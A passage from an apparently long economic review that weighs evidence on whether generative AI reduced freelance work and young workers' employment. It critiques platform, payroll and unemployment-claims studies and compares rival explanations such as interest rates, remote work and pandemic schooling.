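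In the event study, no coefficient before the release differs significantly from zero, and the gap widens over the nine months after it. A placebo test with a false release date of November 2021 gives an estimate of −0.020 for jobs, with a standard error of 0.032. The 95% interval, −0.08 to +0.04, excludes a bias as large as the main estimate. This is good evidence against a year-end seasonal dip, though the test has only three months of data before the false date.

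### Placebo draws and propensity-score matching

Liu and colleagues also reassigned treatment at random 1,000 times and found that the real estimates lay far in the tails of the placebo estimates. They describe shuffling the indicator for "treated and after the release" across observations, each of which is one submarket in one month. Such a placebo treatment switches on and off from month to month, like the on-and-off laws in Bertrand and colleagues' experiment, so the placebo estimates vary too little and a real estimate falls in the tail too easily. Reassigning whole submarkets would have been a fairer test. Chance is still unlikely to explain the fall in jobs, because the estimate is seven times its standard error, which Liu and colleagues clustered by submarket.

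The matched re-estimate uses seven features recorded before the release to predict treatment, then pairs each treated submarket with the control that has the nearest propensity score. The matched sample contains 952 submarkets.

| Average per submarket | Treated, unmatched | Control, unmatched | Treated, matched | Control, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 47.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| Clients | 41.2 | 21.3 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
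| Bids | 774 | 406 | 591 | 491 |
| Bidders | 443 | 235 | 363 | 282 |
| Completed jobs | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Contract value | $3,176 | $1,677 | $2,367 | $1,995 |
| Bids per job | 10.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

Matching hardly moved the estimate for jobs, from −0.221 to −0.213 (standard error 0.047). The estimate for contract value grew from −0.315 to −0.362.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the groups were balanced because no difference between them remained statistically significant. However, they do not report standardised mean differences, and the matched treated submarkets still had 25% more jobs than their controls. There were also too few controls. At most 165 of the 952 submarkets in the sample were controls and at least 787 were treated, so each control was used as a match nearly five times on average.

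The choice of features is a bigger limitation. All seven measure how busy a submarket was, and none describes the kind of work or client. A permanent difference in size does not bias a comparison of changes in logs, so removing part of that difference through matching should have little effect on the estimate. If technology start-ups mostly bought code and marketing copy, for example, and cut their spending on freelancers in 2023, the matched estimate would still include that cut.

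### Translators lost work and web developers gained it

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, followed individual freelancers instead of submarkets. They compared translators, and separately web developers, with freelancers in construction design, which has low exposure scores and has been slow to adopt digital tools. Their data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. They left out November and December 2022 to avoid holiday effects and any anticipation of the release.

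The researchers matched freelancers one to one on five features from before the release: number of jobs, experience, average price, hourly rate and client rating. Before matching, translators differed from construction designers by 0.20 to 0.46 standard deviations on every feature, and afterwards by less than 0.05. The largest difference between web developers and construction designers fell from 0.65 to below 0.03. But the calipers, which limit how much matched freelancers can differ, were so tight that only about a fifth of the active freelancers stayed in each comparison. The results therefore describe translators and web developers whose records resembled those of construction designers.

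| Outcome | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted per month, log | −0.094 (0.014) | +0.062 (0.011) |
| Monthly earnings, log | −0.353 (0.072) | +0.510 (0.065) |
| Jobs, with synthetic control weights | −0.055 | +0.038 |

Qiao and colleagues convert the coefficients in the first two rows into a 9.0% fall in jobs and a 29.7% fall in earnings for translators, and a 6.4% rise in jobs and a 66.5% rise in earnings for web developers. The estimates in the last row use a weighted combination of controls that reproduces each group's earlier path, instead of the matched controls. Both estimates have the same sign as before but are about 40% smaller.

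The event study measures the gaps relative to October 2022. For jobs, the coefficients for the five earlier months lie between −0.036 and +0.013 for translators and between −0.021 and +0.027 for web developers, and none is significant. In January 2023 they jump to −0.077 for translators and +0.070 for web developers. By September the translators' coefficient has reached −0.134, while the web developers' is almost unchanged at +0.074. A slow drift would not produce the jump in January. But the early coefficients have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the study could have missed an earlier gap of 0.04, which is less than half of the effect for translators but about two thirds of the effect for web developers.

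### The proposed inflection point

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results with a model in which $n$ identical freelancers compete to supply the same service. AI can complete a share $a$ of the tasks in each job, which reduces a freelancer's cost per job from $c$ to $(1-a)c$. It also allows some clients to do without a freelancer, which lowers demand. If freelancer $j$ does $q_j$ jobs, the price is

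$$p = S(a) - b\sum_j q_j$$

where $b$ is positive and $S(a)$, the size of the market, falls as AI improves. In equilibrium each freelancer does

$$q^* = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{(n+1)\,b}$$

jobs and makes a profit of $b(q^*)^2$. A small improvement in AI therefore helps freelancers if $S'(a) + c$ is positive and hurts them if it is negative. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave at an increasing rate as AI improves, so the sign changes once, at the inflection point $a^*$ where $S'(a^*) = -c$.

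If $S(a) = 100 - 40a^2$ and $c = 40$, the numerator is $60 + 40a - 40a^2$, which rises from 60 to 70 as AI's share of the tasks goes from zero to a half, then falls back to 60 as the share approaches one. On this account, ChatGPT had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development, where it could check code and supply functions but not complete a project. That describes the models of 2023, and the theory predicts that the web developers' gains would end as AI improved.

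The model cannot predict where an occupation's inflection point lies, but it does predict that a market where AI has begun to reduce work will not gain work from further improvements in AI. Qiao and colleagues tested this in 13 markets by estimating a separate effect for GPT-4, the stronger AI model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Only three markets lost work after ChatGPT (translation, writing and language tutoring), so only those three could have contradicted the prediction. None of them gained work after GPT-4. Four other markets went from a gain after ChatGPT to a loss after GPT-4, but none of the four losses in jobs was significant at the 5% level.

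The results for the 13 markets also cast doubt on the control group. Ten markets gained work relative to construction design, and photography gained the most (+0.214), even though image generators had come out the year before. A slump in construction design would make every other market appear to gain. If rising interest rates slowed building and reduced construction designers' work by 0.062 on the log scale, correcting for that would eliminate the web developers' gain and increase the translators' loss from 0.094 to 0.156. The gap of about 0.16 between translators and web developers is more reliable because both are compared with the same control group, so the effect of a slump there largely cancels out.

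### Writers and image-makers on Upwork

In April 2023, Hui and colleagues collected the public profiles and job histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers who each worked in a single occupation. To study ChatGPT, they compared a treated group offering writing, editing and proofreading with a control group in less affected occupations. For image generators, the treated group offered design, image editing and art. The treatment date for this group was April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, three months before Midjourney appeared.

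Hui and colleagues estimate almost identical effects for two groups of workers affected at different dates. Monthly jobs fell by 2.0% (standard error 0.4) and monthly income by 5.2% (1.6) after ChatGPT's release, and by 2.1% (0.5) and 5.2% (1.9) after the release of the image generators. In both event studies, the affected and comparison groups moved together beforehand and then diverged. A single shock in late 2022 cannot explain both declines, because design work began to fall that spring. Writers with strong records, as shown by Upwork's "Top Rated" badge or a high success rate, lost more jobs than others.

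The income estimates are less certain because they depend on the controls in the main regression, which are each freelancer's past income and number of past jobs. These change over time, so ChatGPT could have affected them after its release. Without the controls, the estimated fall in income is 3.5% for writing (2.3) and 2.2% for image work (2.4), and neither is significant. The estimated falls in the number of jobs remain significant.

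Hui and colleagues also matched freelancers on broad categories of past employment, past income, education, badges, success rate and hourly rate. The estimated income loss for writers rose to 7.4%, while their job loss barely changed, at 2.2%. But badges, success rates and hourly rates come from the April 2023 profiles. If ChatGPT had already led some writers to lower their rates, matching on those rates would pair them with the wrong controls.

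The third check uses the same freelancers a year earlier as the control group, which removes seasonal patterns. The estimated income losses are larger, about 9% for writers and 16% for image-makers, but any general decline in freelancing between the two years would also appear as an effect of AI.

Liu and colleagues found no significant change in image-related jobs on the platform they studied. Their estimate after ChatGPT's release, −0.054 (0.034), is compatible with both no effect and a fall of up to 11%, so it does not contradict the Upwork result.

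### Is the fall 2% or 14%?

A 2% fall in writers' jobs looks tiny beside a 20% fall in a submarket's jobs, but part of the difference comes from how the studies treat months without work. The average Upwork freelancer in these data started a job in only 18% of months, and zero has no logarithm. Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

$$\ln\left(y + \sqrt{y^2 + 1}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine behaves like a logarithm for large values, but near zero it is almost a straight line, and going from no jobs to one raises it by 0.88. A coefficient of −0.020 therefore means roughly 0.02 fewer jobs a month. The average was 0.35 jobs a month, so the fall is closer to 6% than to the 2% a logarithm would imply.

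A Poisson regression estimates the proportional change in the average count and can handle zeros. Hui and colleagues report one as a robustness check. Its coefficient for writers is −0.154 (standard error 0.060), a fall of 14%. The 95% interval, from 4% to 24%, includes Liu and colleagues' estimate. The same model's estimate for image-makers is too imprecise to be useful.

The large earnings effects in Qiao and colleagues' study have a similar problem, in the opposite direction. Their data also include many months with no earnings, which the study presumably handles by taking the log of earnings plus one. Going from nothing to one $600 job, a typical price among the matched web developers, raises that measure by 6.4. If the share of months in which web developers had work rose by 6.4 percentage points, as another of the study's outcomes suggests, that alone would raise average log earnings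 by 0.41, most of the 0.51 in the table. Measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars would turn the reported 66.5% gain into one of more than 100%, so only the sign of the result is informative.

Counts for whole markets avoid most of this problem because they are rarely zero. For business writing, Qiao and colleagues estimate that log jobs per freelancer fell by 0.079, while the log of total filled jobs fell by 0.276, a 24% drop in the number of jobs.

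### Moving between submarkets and leaving the platform

Freelancers choose which jobs to bid for, so displaced workers can move into the control group within a day. This is a serious problem for Liu and colleagues' estimate of bids because their control group is small. Before ChatGPT, their treated submarkets together attracted about 710,000 bids a month and the control submarkets about 67,000. If just 1% of the treated bids had moved to the control submarkets, bids there would have risen by 11%, and the comparison would show a relative fall of nearly 12 percentage points even if nobody had stopped bidding. This is less of a problem for the number of jobs, because clients decide how many to post and a client who needs a translation cannot buy something else instead.

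Liu and colleagues acknowledge this movement between submarkets and measure it. Among freelancers active both before and after the release, those who had bid only in treated submarkets increased the programming share of their bids by 2.3 percentage points relative to those who had bid only in control submarkets. The increase was 10.8 points among freelancers who had already earned money on the platform, while the share fell slightly among those who had not. Jobs fell as much in programming submarkets as in other treated submarkets, but bids fell much less, which fits with ChatGPT making it easier to bid for programming work. All the programming submarkets are in the treated group, so these particular moves do not contaminate the controls.

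The study also reports that exposed freelancers who moved towards programming kept their earnings, while the others lost about 19%. This is weak evidence that moving protected them, because Liu and colleagues sorted people by what they did after the release, and the ones who moved may have been more capable to begin with.

Work can also leave the platform altogether. Platform records don't show whether a client who stops posting jobs is using ChatGPT, has hired an employee, or has rehired a favourite freelancer directly. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes, which makes large unseen moves less likely. However, their own data include only profiles that were active in April 2023, so writers who had closed their accounts are missing, and the estimated losses are probably too small.

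Short follow-up periods limit all three studies. Hui and colleagues have five months of data after ChatGPT's release, Liu and colleagues nine, and Qiao and colleagues ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that demand might follow a U-shape, recovering once clients and freelancers have adapted. The results from freelancing also may not apply to employees. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes fairly consistent losses in automatable freelance work but mixed evidence for the wider labour market.

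### Freelance demand since the first studies

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu published another platform study in 2025. According to the summary in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), demand for writing and coding dropped 21% relative to demand for manual-intensive jobs in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Clients also posted 17% fewer image-creation jobs after image generators became available. The first figure is close to Liu and colleagues' estimate, but the second is a larger drop than any in their interval for image work, so either the platforms or the control groups must differ.

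Also in 2025, Teutloff and colleagues divided freelance work into narrower groups of skills. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), they found that demand fell for writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. In fields that complement AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. An average over all programming work would hide this difference. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancing in Kenya, also criticizes the use of broad submarkets such as "text" and "programming", because tasks vary within an occupation.

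*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks firms' spending into 2025, using payment data from Ramp, an American expense-management company where Stevens works. The sample consists of firms that bought from freelance marketplaces in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

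The decline did not reverse among these firms, which counts against a quick U-shaped recovery, but these figures do not show how much of the decline AI caused. Stevens chose firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have stopped anyway once their projects ended. Following a similar group of firms from 2018 to 2021 would show how many usually stop, but his data begin in 2021.

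Stevens's difference-in-differences estimate has the same weakness. He measures a firm's exposure to AI by the marketplaces' share of its spending in the second quarter of 2022, then estimates how that share changed. Firms with an unusually high share in that quarter would tend to return to normal even without AI (regression to the mean). He also reports that the most exposed firms had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT.

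By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed firms had added about $0.03 of AI spending for every $1 they cut from freelance marketplaces, and the next most exposed group had added $0.30. Stevens treats this ratio as the price of replacing freelancers with AI, which assumes that AI caused the whole cut. If half of the cut was ordinary turnover, the most exposed firms added about $0.06 of AI spending for every $1 they cut because of AI. The AI spending may also have paid for work that no freelancer had done before.

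## Were AI-exposed occupations losing ground before ChatGPT?

The firms in Stevens's data that relied most on freelancers were already spending less on them before ChatGPT was released. Studies of American employees have the same difficulty, because exposed occupations had begun losing ground before late 2022. Since then, young people's employment in those occupations has fallen well behind their employment elsewhere. Researchers disagree about what the earlier decline means. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll records, consider AI a plausible cause of the gap among young workers, although they call their findings descriptive. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), using unemployment-insurance claims, argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's release is a poor natural experiment for studying jobs.

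### Payroll records for young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. A smaller sample of firms with records since January 2018 shows what happened before the pandemic.

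By June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In the data ending in July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

About 30% of the records have no job title, and the researchers fill many of these gaps from the same worker's other records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 12% when the gaps are filled and by 8% when they are not. In both cases, young workers' employment grows in the least exposed fifths.

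To add control variables, Brynjolfsson and colleagues run a regression for each age group:

$$\Delta_i = a + \sum_{q=2}^{5} b_q Q_{iq} + c'Z_i + e_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the proportional change in employment in occupation $i$ between November 2022 and June 2026, $Q_{iq}$ is 1 if the occupation is in exposure fifth $q$, and $Z_i$ contains the controls. The table gives $b_5$, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, for workers aged 22–25, with standard errors in brackets.

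| Controls | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Remote work | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| College share | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| All three | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

Of the three controls, only the college share changes the estimate much, cutting it from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points in the first sample. With all three, the 95% interval runs from −19 to +3 points, which includes both the original gap and no gap. Education may be a confounder or a channel through which AI acts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as a range.

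Comparing occupations within the same firm also gives a smaller gap, with employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falling by 6.8 log points relative to the least exposed fifth (p = 0.03). This estimate is fragile. The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a fall of 11.7 log points (p = 0.02). With new data and corrected occupation codes, the same sample rules now give a fall of 5.3 log points (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has been steadier, at −10.5 log points in the first version and −12.8 now.

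### Are older workers a good placebo group?

Without controls, the gap for workers aged 26–30 is −4.8 points (standard error 3.3). For the four older groups, the gap is between −1.4 and +3.1 points, and none of these estimates is significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat experienced workers as a placebo group because a general slump in exposed occupations should affect them too.

Employment among older workers is less useful for detecting a hiring freeze, and the payroll records show that the gap among young workers opened through hiring. Departures fell in both groups of occupations, at least as much in the most exposed. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes American firms as hiring little and dismissing few workers, and notes that young adults are often the first to suffer because they depend on new vacancies. Such a freeze could produce the age pattern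 without AI if it were more severe in exposed occupations.

The college-share control also narrows the difference between age groups. The exposure gap is 18.0 points larger for workers aged 22–25 than for those aged 35–40 without the control, and 10.4 points larger with it. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupations therefore does not remove whatever the control captures, perhaps because that factor affects new graduates more than established ones.

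### A weaker gap in the national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the survey grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth (95% interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with 13.2 points less in the payroll records. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll sample, barely changes its gap, which becomes 1.9 points.

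Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights respondents in 2024 and advises against comparing totals across years. Without weights, the gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of the payroll figure.

The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the payroll records and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did 7.4 points worse than unexposed ones in the payroll records but 24.5 points better in the survey.

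Professional services employ 34% of ADP's young workers, against 22% of young workers nationally, but this explains little. Weighting the payroll gap in each of five sectors by the survey's employment shares reduces the average from about 12.6 points to 10.9, by a rough calculation. Differences between ADP's clients and other employers in the same sector probably matter more. The payroll sample contains few small firms, and it grew twice as fast as total American employment because it includes only firms that survived. If young people who could not get exposed jobs at these firms found them at smaller ones, the payroll records would overstate the national decline.

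### The pandemic boom and its reversal

In the longer payroll sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points.

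The decline was about as fast before ChatGPT as after it. A fall of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 is about 5.4 points a year, and a fall of 17 points over the next 43 months is about 4.7. If the earlier pace had continued, it would account for the whole later decline. A sensitivity analysis that allows violations of parallel trends as large as the earlier ones therefore could not rule out a zero effect.

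Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the reversal of a temporary boom should stop once it is complete, but this decline continued for more than three years after that point, including a period when interest rates levelled off and then fell. They assume that exposed occupations would have settled at their 2018–19 position. Firms that had hired too many young people might have temporarily cut their numbers below the usual level, but that correction should fade, and the gap was still widening in 2026.

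Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) object that the decline came too soon for AI to be its main cause. Almost half of the fall that the payroll study had recorded when they wrote had appeared by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. The gap has since widened to 19%. If nearly half of a 15% shortfall had appeared by June 2023, that early part is less than two fifths of the current gap. Their objection is strongest for those first months, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. It does not apply to the widening in 2025 and 2026, when many more workers were using much more capable models.

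### Unemployment claims by occupation

Frank and colleagues study workers of all ages. Each month, every American state reports how many people are claiming unemployment benefits and which of 22 broad occupation groups they last worked in. The researchers use these reports from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate an occupation's unemployment risk in each state and month:

$$p = \frac{4u}{4u + e}$$

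Here $u$ is the number of claimants in one week of the month and $e$ is the number of people employed in the occupation. The factor of four scales the weekly count up to a month. It probably overstates the level of risk, because most people claim for longer than a week, but it has little effect on proportional comparisons.

The table shows average risk for five of the groups. The exposure score is the unweighted average for the detailed occupations in each group.

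| Occupation group | Exposure score | Risk 2015–19 (%) | Risk 2022 (%) | Risk 2023–25 (%) | Change from 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | +87 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | +22 |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | +39 |
| Production | 0.13 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 | +27 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.07 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | +5 |

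Quarterly figures show that risk in the most exposed occupations reached a low in early 2022, started rising months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. A difference-in-differences comparison of the last two periods would hide this timing and suggest that the deterioration came after the release. Frank and colleagues conclude that other forces contributed materially to the rise. They doubt that GitHub Copilot could explain it, because risk also rose early in office work, engineering and law. In Alaska, California and Washington, however, risk for computer occupations rose after the release, so timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause there.

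The choice of baseline matters here too, because 2022 was an unusually good year. Risk in 2023–25 was on average about 1% lower than in 2015–19 in the five most exposed groups, but more than a fifth lower in the five least exposed. Exposed occupations are therefore worse off relative to less exposed ones than they were before the pandemic, as they are in the payroll records. Some of this may reflect construction's long recovery after 2015 rather than changes in office work.

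### Searching for the date of the change

Instead of assuming that the change came in November 2022, Frank and colleagues let an algorithm choose the dates. For each fifth of occupations by exposure, the algorithm divides the monthly series of log risk, $y_t$, into segments and finds the division that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{segment } j} (y_t - \bar{y}_j)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of breaks and $\bar{y}_j$ is the average in segment $j$. More breaks always improve the fit, so the researchers choose $k$ with a criterion that penalises each extra break. They also require every segment to last at least 12 months.

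The algorithm finds breaks in all five series in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. It finds another between April and June 2023, but only in the three most exposed fifths. Frank and colleagues interpret this last break as risk levelling off or falling.

The search for breaks is a weaker test of ChatGPT's timing than it appears. After a break in April 2022, the 12-month rule allows no other until April 2023, so the algorithm could place one at ChatGPT's release only by dropping the one in April 2022. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, the next break comes in April 2023, the first month the rule allows. The method also represents a gradual rise as a series of steps, so it is poorly suited to dating a slow change. The April 2022 break appears in the least exposed occupations too, so it is not evidence of anything specific to exposed ones.

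### Does the interest rate explain the rise in claims?

Frank and colleagues also test whether exposed occupations did worse when interest rates were high. They regress the logarithm (base 10) of unemployment risk on exposure $L$, the Federal Reserve's policy rate $r$, and an indicator $G$ for the months after ChatGPT's release. The terms that matter are

$$\beta_1 (L \times r) + \beta_2 (L \times G) + \beta_3 (L \times r \times G)$$

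Without $L \times r$, the estimate of $\beta_2$ is 0.261 and highly significant. Since $10^{0.261} = 1.82$, risk in a fully exposed occupation would have risen by 82% relative to an unexposed one, apparently because of AI. With $L \times r$ included, the estimate becomes −0.110 and is no longer significant. The two terms that contain both exposure and the ChatGPT indicator then explain less than 0.1% of the variation in risk.

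In a simpler version of the model, without ChatGPT terms, risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%. The interest rate could therefore account for most of the narrowing of this gap in the claims data.

The data cannot separate the two explanations, so this result does not show that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so high rates and ChatGPT's availability almost coincide. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as their central point, because a study that dates treatment to November 2022 has the same problem.

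The pandemic may also distort the estimated effect of interest rates. Rates were close to zero in 2020 and 2021, when lockdowns put many restaurant and shop workers out of work but few office workers. The regression may therefore attribute to low interest rates an advantage that exposed occupations got from remote work. Extending the pre-ChatGPT pattern to an interest rate of 5% predicts that fully exposed occupations would have about 50% *more* risk than unexposed ones, which did not happen. The negative post-release terms correct that prediction, so they are not evidence that AI protected exposed workers.

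The significance levels are also doubtful. Frank and colleagues cluster standard errors by state and by month, but exposure varies only across 22 occupation groups, and a shock to computing affects every state.

### People who were never hired

Claims data miss most of the people the payroll study focuses on. Graduates who cannot find a first job usually do not qualify for benefits and have no previous occupation for the state to record. Hiring of 22-year-old programmers could therefore fall for years without directly affecting claims. Some people who lose a job also do not apply, or have used up their benefits. Broad occupation groups hide differences too, since "office and administrative support" alone combines 51 detailed occupations.

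It could still have an indirect effect, because the number of people claiming depends on how long they take to find work as well as on how many lose their jobs. If firms stop hiring, claims can rise even while layoffs fall. The rise in claims is therefore compatible with the payroll study's finding that departures fell.

To study new entrants, Frank and colleagues turn to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class $g$, they compare its share of the most exposed tenth of jobs started in a month with its share of all jobs started in that month:

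$$100 \times \frac{p(g \mid t, \text{high exposure}) - p(g \mid t)}{p(g \mid t)}$$

A graduating class that took 10% of all jobs but 9% of the highly exposed ones would score −10, because its share of the exposed jobs was 10% lower than its share of all jobs. The classes of 2021 and 2022 scored significantly lower than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage after graduation. Their scores were lower both before and after ChatGPT's release, with little change at the release. The classes did not differ significantly in the least exposed tenth of jobs, which served as a placebo test.

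This is evidence that graduates' difficulties began early, but recent classes were also under-represented in better-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to exposed jobs. When the researchers follow each class for the same 12 months, 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs found work sooner than their classmates, as in earlier classes. The full data, without this restriction, suggest that 2023 and 2024 graduates who entered exposed jobs searched longer than their classmates.

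Both studies find that exposed occupations were weakening before ChatGPT, and they differ mainly on what happened afterward. In the claims data, risk levelled off, which Frank and colleagues find hard to reconcile with AI spreading through the economy. In the payroll records, the gap kept widening, but only for the age group that the claims data cover worst. Frank and colleagues also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis of job ads, which found that the relative decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT and was similar for junior and senior jobs. These findings are harder to explain if AI mainly affects beginners.

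### Rising interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, attribute the pattern to the sharpest rise in American interest rates in four decades. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they place the turning point for AI-exposed workers months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by summer 2023. When borrowing becomes more expensive, firms may postpone expansion, and leaving vacancies unfilled is easier than dismissing staff, so much of the effect would fall on young people.

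Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the interest-rate explanation with an index from Zens, Böck and Zörner that measures how strongly each occupation responded to past changes in monetary policy. Occupations with high AI exposure tend to score lower on it (a correlation of about −0.33), because the most rate-sensitive jobs include construction. If the 2022 rate increase had worked like earlier ones, it would have hurt the control group more than the exposed occupations and hidden part of the gap between them. This is why controlling for the index leaves the estimate at −0.178.

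The index comes from changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss pressures that mattered in 2022, such as technology firms losing cheap finance. Frank and colleagues avoid this problem by using the policy rate itself, but they cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in 2022. The two results are compatible because the first shows that occupations' past sensitivity to interest rates does not explain the gap, while the second shows that rates and exposed workers' risk rose together.

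In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect total employment, but not that they explain the much larger decline in entry-level hiring. The gap has widened since rates peaked, which supports their view. This evidence would be stronger if overall hiring had recovered, but firms were still hiring little in 2026.

### Remote work

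Firms may have become less willing to hire beginners because it is harder to train them when their colleagues work from home. Remote work is most common in the office jobs that language models can assist with, so its effect on hiring could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

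Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll records and got the opposite result. The table shows the change since 2019 in the share of new hires who are junior, in percentage points, associated with one additional standard deviation of AI exposure or remote work.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, on its own | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.81 | −1.06 |
| Remote work, on its own | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
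| AI exposure, both included | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.85 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, both included | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

When the regression includes both AI exposure and remote work, the decline is associated with AI exposure, while the estimates for remote work are positive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lambert and Schindler to the different samples. Different definitions of "junior" may also contribute, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority rating for each role.

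Using 2019 as the base year may make the decline look larger and earlier than it was. The figure for 2018 is almost as low as the figure for 2022, which suggests that 2019 was an unusually good year for junior hiring in exposed occupations. Measured from 2018, the estimate with both included is −0.05 in 2022, −0.26 in 2024 and −0.93 in 2025, so most of the fall comes in the last year. That timing fits AI better as an explanation than remote work, which spread in 2020, although one year of data is weak evidence.

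### Schooling during the pandemic

People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 were at school or starting college when the pandemic closed classrooms. If they learned less, employers might hire fewer of them for work that depends on their schooling. This could affect AI-exposed occupations more because they employ more graduates. Of the rival explanations, this one best fits the large effect of controlling for each occupation's college share.

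It does not explain everything in the payroll records. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed. Employment in the two groups also diverged among workers up to age 30, most of whom had left school before 2020. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. This pattern looks more like a problem for graduates in general than an effect of AI, unless AI has also reduced hiring in graduate occupations with lower exposure.

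The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers at every level of education. Lost learning at college cannot explain the slower growth among young adults who never attended. AI exposure does not fully explain it either, because jobs that do not require a degree tend to be less exposed.

### The tax treatment of software research

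Before 2022, American firms could deduct domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, in the year they paid them. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would have no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it would owe at least $168,000 in federal tax (21% of $800,000).

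Frank and colleagues raise this as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It could matter for programmers, but it cannot explain most of the payroll gap. Leaving out computer occupations changes the estimate for young workers only from −0.193 to −0.190, and leaving out technology firms changes it to −0.166. The same results count against the idea that technology firms were merely reversing excessive hiring from the pandemic.

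### Evidence that would separate these causes from AI

The explanations make different predictions about who should be affected and how the gap should change.

| Explanation | Where the decline should be largest | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Firms that use AI to complete tasks beginners used to do | The gap grows as use spreads, even if interest rates fall |
| Interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing or outside investors | Junior hiring recovers, perhaps slowly, once credit is cheaper |
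| Remote work | Teams that still work from home | Junior hiring recovers in firms that return to the office |
| Pandemic schooling | People whose education the closures disrupted | The gap moves up the age range with them, and later graduates do better |
| Tax change | Software developers in the United States | Hiring recovers after Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025 |

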